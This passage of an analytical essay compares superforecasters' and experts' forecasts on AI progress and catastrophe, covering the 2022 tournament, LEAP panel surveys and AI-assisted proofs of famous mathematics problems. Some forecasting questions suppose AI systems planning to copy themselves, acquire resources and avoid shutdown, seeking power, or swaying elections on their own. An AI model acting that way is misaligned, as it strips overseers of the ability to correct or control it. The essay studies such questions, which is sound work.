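| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in tonnes a year | 10,000 | 320,000 | 600,000 |

Both groups were too optimistic on these two questions, but this time the superforecasters were closer. A habit of expecting little change would have made a forecaster less accurate on the AI tests and more accurate here.

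The institute also compared the forecasters with two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have been slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule.

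These results partly support both sides of the AI debate. The skeptics preferred to start from how things have usually gone, as the no-change rule does. Some of the concerned group extended trends in computing power, and the trend rule did at least as well as the crowd. However, the institute notes that the questions were easy for these rules, because many were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The rules' success across all 38 questions doesn't show that either would have predicted the AI results.

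Accuracy on these questions also had no clear relationship to people's estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So far, people with low estimates of AI risk have not been noticeably better at predicting events. This weakens the argument that low estimates deserve more trust because the people who best predicted others' forecasts tended to give them.

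The result also does not show that all the estimates are equally credible. The score combines questions on every subject, so someone with a good understanding of AI could lose her advantage on questions about hydrogen. Questions about rare events do little to separate good forecasters from mediocre ones when nearly everyone gives a low probability and the events don't occur.

### Slow machines and slow societies

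The AI results are evidence against only one version of the premise of slow change, the expectation that AI's abilities would improve slowly. They are more direct evidence against the view of some superforecasters in the tournament that recent progress in AI was hype. Over the next three years, test scores rose more than past disappointments would have suggested.

But the skeptics' argument in 2023 was largely about slow adoption. An AI can reach gold-medal standard in mathematics before any hospital or factory changes how it works. None of the institute's highlighted results measures how quickly AI is spreading through the economy. The climate results come nearest to testing slow adoption, and the skeptics' instinct held up well there. They are only a loose comparison, though, because carbon-capture plants must be built one at a time, while a new language model can reach millions of people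 over the internet.

The test scores are even weaker evidence about whether capable AI would be dangerous. They should matter to someone whose low estimate of extinction risk depends on AI arriving late, but only up to a point. In the follow-up survey, the superforecasters' median forecasts were a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 if it arrived. If the test results made a forecaster with those views certain that AGI would arrive by 2070, her estimate of extinction would be 1%, a third of the AI experts' 3% in the tournament. To go higher, she would have to change her mind about what AGI would do.

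The AI and climate results also offer no direct evidence about other premises from the 2023 debate, such as how common dangerous goals would be, how hard it is to kill everyone, or whether humanity survives by default. A skeptic who relied mainly on those premises could have got all four AI tests wrong and still have no strong reason to change a low estimate.

### The mathematics question from 2023

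An event that the 2023 project considered as a possible crux has already happened. The organizers asked whether by 2030 an AI would be responsible for solving a famous open problem. The problem had to be the Collatz conjecture (a simple-looking puzzle about sequences of whole numbers), an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In an appendix, Rosenberg and colleagues say an AI would count as responsible if a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy judged that "the key pieces of a solution were identified using prompts to an AI system".

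On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. It is on Hilbert's list and is also one of the seven Millennium problems, as Yates explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

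Alpöge guided the search, but the question covered only the key pieces, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the flow of fluids, also supports a yes. OpenAI had released it in September, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Unless the panel reads the wording very strictly, the answer is yes, more than three years before the deadline.

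These are the medians from 2023:

| | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI would solve such a problem by 2030 | 10% | 20% |
| Risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 if it did | 20% | 0.12% |
| Risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 if it did not | 23.75% | 0.10% |

The skeptics thought this twice as likely as the concerned group did. They also thought it more likely that AI would be able to write long programs without bugs (70% versus 65%). So skeptics did not always assume that AI's abilities would progress slowly, at least by the spring of 2023.

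By their own forecasts, the proof should barely change either group's estimate of the risk. The median estimate if AI solved one of the problems was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the skeptics, the same as each group's final median. The typical skeptic gave the same estimate whether or not AI succeeded. That makes sense if the skeptics' doubts were about AI's goals and its power over the physical world, since a machine can prove theorems without having goals. It is less clear why the concerned group's median was lower if AI succeeded than if it didn't. Perhaps some members hoped that an AI this good at mathematics would help solve the alignment problem.

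Participants spent about ten minutes on this question and might react differently to the real event. They were also asked only about a solution "by 2030", so someone answering in 2023 may have pictured one lucky result in 2029, and could reasonably learn more from two Millennium problems being solved within three months in 2026. The organizers could test this by asking the same 22 people again. If the skeptics' estimates have barely moved, their 2023 answers were a good guide to their reasoning. If the estimates have risen a lot, some of the other cruxes that looked weak in 2023 may be stronger.

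### What will be known in 2030

Evaluators have published assessments of how far AI models can act without human help. The answer to the 2023 crux about dangerous abilities would be yes only if they concluded that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

In the version that participants spent an hour on, the concerned group gave this a 25% chance and the skeptics gave it 1%. A positive answer would raise the skeptics' median estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group's median would be 25% after a positive answer and about 23% after a negative one. Within the concerned group, Xander would add ten percentage points after a positive answer because dangerous AI would be closer than expected, while Zoe would be a little less worried because the evaluators would have done their job well. James, a skeptic, pointed out that the abilities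 might be very weak and that the finding would probably lead people to work harder on safety.

This question stays open until the end of 2030, when most of the others from the project will also resolve. Here are some of them, with the median probability from each group:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| An AI forecasts more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% |
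| An AI can reliably write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 70% |
| An AI with general robotic skills can assemble a complicated model car | 20% | 5% |
| An AI causes more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 3% |
| Developers try to disable an AI that cost at least $10 million because it sought power | 30% | 5% |
| An AI intentionally sways a democratic election without anyone directing it | 2% | 0.3% |
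| One of the four leading AI labs is in a country that is not a democracy | 10% | 20% |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 12% | 5% |
| International agreements stop AI development for at least six months | 5% | 3% |
| At least 15% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem | 5% | 5% |

The project had 33 questions about events by 2030. The concerned group gave the higher probability on 26 of them and the skeptics on four, counting only the one-hour version of questions that had two versions. The concerned group was more likely to expect disasters, but also a collapse in investment and an international pause, which would slow AI down. Adding up each group's medians gives a rough forecast of how many of the 33 events will happen: about eight for the concerned group and four for the skeptics. The final count will therefore test whether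 these years are more eventful than usual. If few of the events happen, that would favor the skeptics, for much the same reason that the no-change rule did well in the tournament.

On the first question in the table, superforecasters may now expect faster progress than experts do. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute on when AI would beat a benchmark set by superforecasters in 2024. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. This benchmark differs from the 2023 question, and superforecasters know more about forecasting than about most things an AI might do. Still, superforecasters gave the earliest date, which suggests that they don't assume AI always improves slowly.

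The 2022 tournament also has questions that resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute also lists questions on American spending on computer research, the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services, and the share of people in rich countries who are in the labor force. The last two should test the premise of slow social change better than any benchmark. If AI can do most kinds of office work by 2030 and those figures have hardly moved, the skeptics will have been right that societies adopt new technology slowly, even though many superforecasters were wrong about how quickly the technology would improve.

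## The expert panel that has asked all groups since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about once a month since June 2025 and plans to continue for at least three years. The questions cover AI's abilities and its spread through society. The institute repeats some questions to the same people, so it can check whether a gap between groups closes because individuals change their minds. So far, the panel's experts and superforecasters have agreed far more than those in the 2022 tournament did.

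### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts had completed at least one survey by November 2025. They were 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The panel also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

The organizers drew up lists of experts from citation counts, top-rated conference papers, contributors to leading AI models and the staff of policy institutes. This was more systematic than taking applications from experts, as the 2022 tournament did, but only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on the lists took part. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents, while people with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents. When the organizers reweighted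 the answers to correct for these and other differences, most forecasts hardly changed.

Each survey has five or six questions. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, with prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

### Small gaps in the first three surveys

Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on every forecast for which one direction clearly meant more AI progress. They found no statistically significant difference between experts and superforecasters on 69% of them. Superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%. Leaving ties aside, a randomly chosen expert would expect faster progress than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

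Some of the remaining gaps were large. The median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. Driverless taxis were already carrying passengers, so the disagreement was mostly about how fast they would spread, much like the one over slow adoption in the 2023 debate. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to earn 45% of the sales of recently approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%. Drugs take many years to get through trials and approval, so superforecasters don't seem to expect slow adoption everywhere.

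The four expert professions hardly differed in their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared each of the six pairs of professions on 68 forecasts. Of these 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not consistently more skeptical than the others, and people in the AI industry were not consistently more optimistic. The panel has few enough people from each profession that modest differences could have gone unnoticed.

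Members of the same group disagreed much more. For example, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

All the groups gave similar forecasts on that question. The median expert gave it a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2027, but by November 2026 mathematicians and AI companies had used AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and prove the Riemann hypothesis.

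Similar forecasts can rest on different premises. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey in which the two groups again mostly agreed. In their written explanations, some forecasters attributed the boom in data centers to a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in large revenue.

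### What changed by the spring of 2026

In the eighth survey, in April and May 2026, the organizers repeated a question from the first one. They asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. These are some of the results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026):

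| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Average expected impact by 2040, asked in 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 |
| Average expected impact by 2040, asked in 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
| Median year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |
| Median chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% | 80% |
| Median year for that agreement, if it happens | 2050 | 2047 |

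AGI here means a commercial system that does at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, and costs at most five times as much as a human. Superforecasters gave earlier dates than the experts on both questions about AI's abilities, although in 2022 they had expected advanced AI later than the experts did.

The impact figures come from the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, so a change in membership can't explain the shift. The gap between the groups fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17, because superforecasters raised their estimates twice as much as experts did.

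AI improved a great deal over those nine months, which may be why both groups raised their estimates. The organizers also publish the panel's results, so members can compare their forecasts with everyone else's. Some superforecasters may have moved towards the experts because they learned what the experts thought, which would be consistent with Aumann's theorem. To separate the two effects, the organizers would need to withhold the results from a random part of the panel.

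The scale measures how large AI's impact will be, not whether it will be good. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases and someone who expects it to kill most people could both choose level 9. Superforecasters and experts nearly agree on the size of the impact but differ somewhat on whether it will be good. On a separate question about AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years, 69.8% of superforecasters expected it to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts.

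### Predicting what the panel will say

The AGI dates are forecasts of when the panel will say that AGI has arrived. People will probably argue about whether it has, and a vote of the panel gives the organizers an answer they can score the forecasts against.

The dates are also conditional on a majority agreeing before 2100. Under that condition, the median expert gave 2050 as the year the probability reaches 50% and 2065 as the year it reaches 75%. If there is an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%), which is in the late 2050s.

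One question in the first survey was harder to interpret. The organizers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The original report incorrectly presented this predicted share of votes as a 23% chance that progress would be rapid.

Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is

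0.20 × 85% + 0.80 × 10% = 25%

However, the single most likely share is 10%, because she thinks progress probably won't be rapid. She could reasonably write 10% or 25%, depending on how the organizers score the answers. Both differ from the 20% chance she gives to rapid progress.

After readers pointed this out, the institute changed the text to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The correction makes the report accurate, but we still can't tell how many respondents gave their own probability instead. One superforecaster later said he had done so by mistake, and others may have done the same without noticing. The organizers could avoid the problem by asking for both the person's own probability and the expected vote. The error affects one of the 18 questions in the first three surveys, so the broader agreement between experts and superforecasters doesn't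 depend on it.

### The return of the catastrophe question

The organizers asked about catastrophe in the ninth survey, in May and June 2026. They used the same threshold as in the 2022 tournament, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, but asked for estimates under different assumptions about AI progress by 2030. If progress is slow, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

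| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These experts seem less worried than the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, who put the risk by 2100 at 12% without assuming any particular speed of progress. Each expert's overall estimate is a weighted average of her estimates for slow, moderate and rapid progress. If every expert considers rapid progress the most dangerous case, no expert's overall estimate can exceed her estimate for that case, so the group's overall median can be at most 10%. It is probably well below that, since few experts are certain that progress will be rapid.

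The institute's summary does not give the superforecasters' medians for AI catastrophe, although they answered the survey too. Comparing those medians with the experts' would show more directly than any other LEAP result whether the 2022 gap has closed.

The summary does give both groups' forecasts for a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70% and the median expert at 62%. In 2022, superforecasters had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 0.73%, so they may expect accidents that stop far short of killing a tenth of humanity.

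Some forecasters expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before anything worse happened. Skeptics in the 2023 debate also expected people to notice the danger and respond. The summary doesn't say whether superforecasters used this argument more often than experts did. The median forecast in both groups was a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

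Forecasters also disagreed about what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in everything that almost any future catastrophe would be partly due to it, while others treated dangers such as war and disease as mostly separate. Two people could therefore expect the same disasters and still give different estimates of AI risk.

### Why the gap is smaller than in 2022

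The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. In 2022, the experts' median estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters', but the two groups' forecast dates for advanced AI were only about a decade apart. Most of the published LEAP comparisons concern AI's abilities, adoption and economic effects. If the organizers had asked only about those subjects in 2022, they might have found fairly small gaps then too.

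But the choice of questions can't explain everything, because superforecasters' forecasts about AGI have also changed. In the follow-up survey to the 2022 tournament, their median chance of AGI by 2070 was 13%. In LEAP, an 80% chance before 2100 and a median year of 2047 imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047. Part of this rise comes from an easier definition. The follow-up survey required AI that could fully replace human labor, or have an equally large effect, while LEAP requires only AI that can do desk work. The rest could come from three years of visible progress or from different people answering. The repeated impact question shows that individual superforecasters changed their minds after the summer of 2025, but LEAP doesn't show what its members thought in 2022.

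The sample of experts has changed too. Many of the 2022 experts had ties to effective altruism or studied existential risk professionally. LEAP has many more economists and people in industry, and its experts gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe, which suggests that the choice of experts affects the results. Murphy and colleagues found that giving less weight to people with ties to effective altruism made little difference, but they tested this on the first three surveys, which did not ask about catastrophe. The finding may not hold for catastrophe, because a safety researcher and an economist could agree about driverless taxis and still disagree completely about extinction.

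The institute could separate the three explanations by putting the original extinction question, unchanged, to both LEAP and the people who answered it in 2022. If LEAP's experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely, the choice of questions would be the main reason for the smaller gap. If they gave similar answers but the 2022 participants still disagreed widely, the sample would be a better explanation. If both gaps had shrunk, the groups would probably have converged since 2022.

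Superforecasters no longer expect capable AI to arrive later than experts do, but they seem to expect it to change the world less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports on the tenth survey, from June and July 2026. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, but 500,000 if it is rapid. Superforecasters also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but the difference was smaller.

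Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would progress.

### Where the safety researchers are

LEAP includes safety researchers but does not report their answers separately. Murphy and colleagues say in a footnote that they counted people as having ties to effective altruism if they identify with the movement, have received funding from it, or focus on AI safety in their work. They used this category only to reweight the results. If 28% of all 339 experts are in the category, that is about 95 people, but the published figures don't show how many of them work on safety.

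Reporting results by profession doesn't separate safety researchers' views from everyone else's. The policy group includes staff from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, and from general think tanks such as Brookings. The computer scientists and industry staff may also include both safety researchers and people with no interest in the subject. If safety researchers are spread across the professions, each profession's median could be similar even if safety researchers disagree sharply with their colleagues.

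The organizers could fix this without recruiting anyone, by asking members whether they work on reducing risks from advanced AI and reporting the answers of those who do and those who don't separately. They would also need to ask about the premises that divided the groups in earlier studies, such as whether people could switch off a dangerous AI. The summaries of the ninth and tenth surveys include no question about losing control of AI, but Murphy and colleagues listed AI safety among the topics for future surveys.
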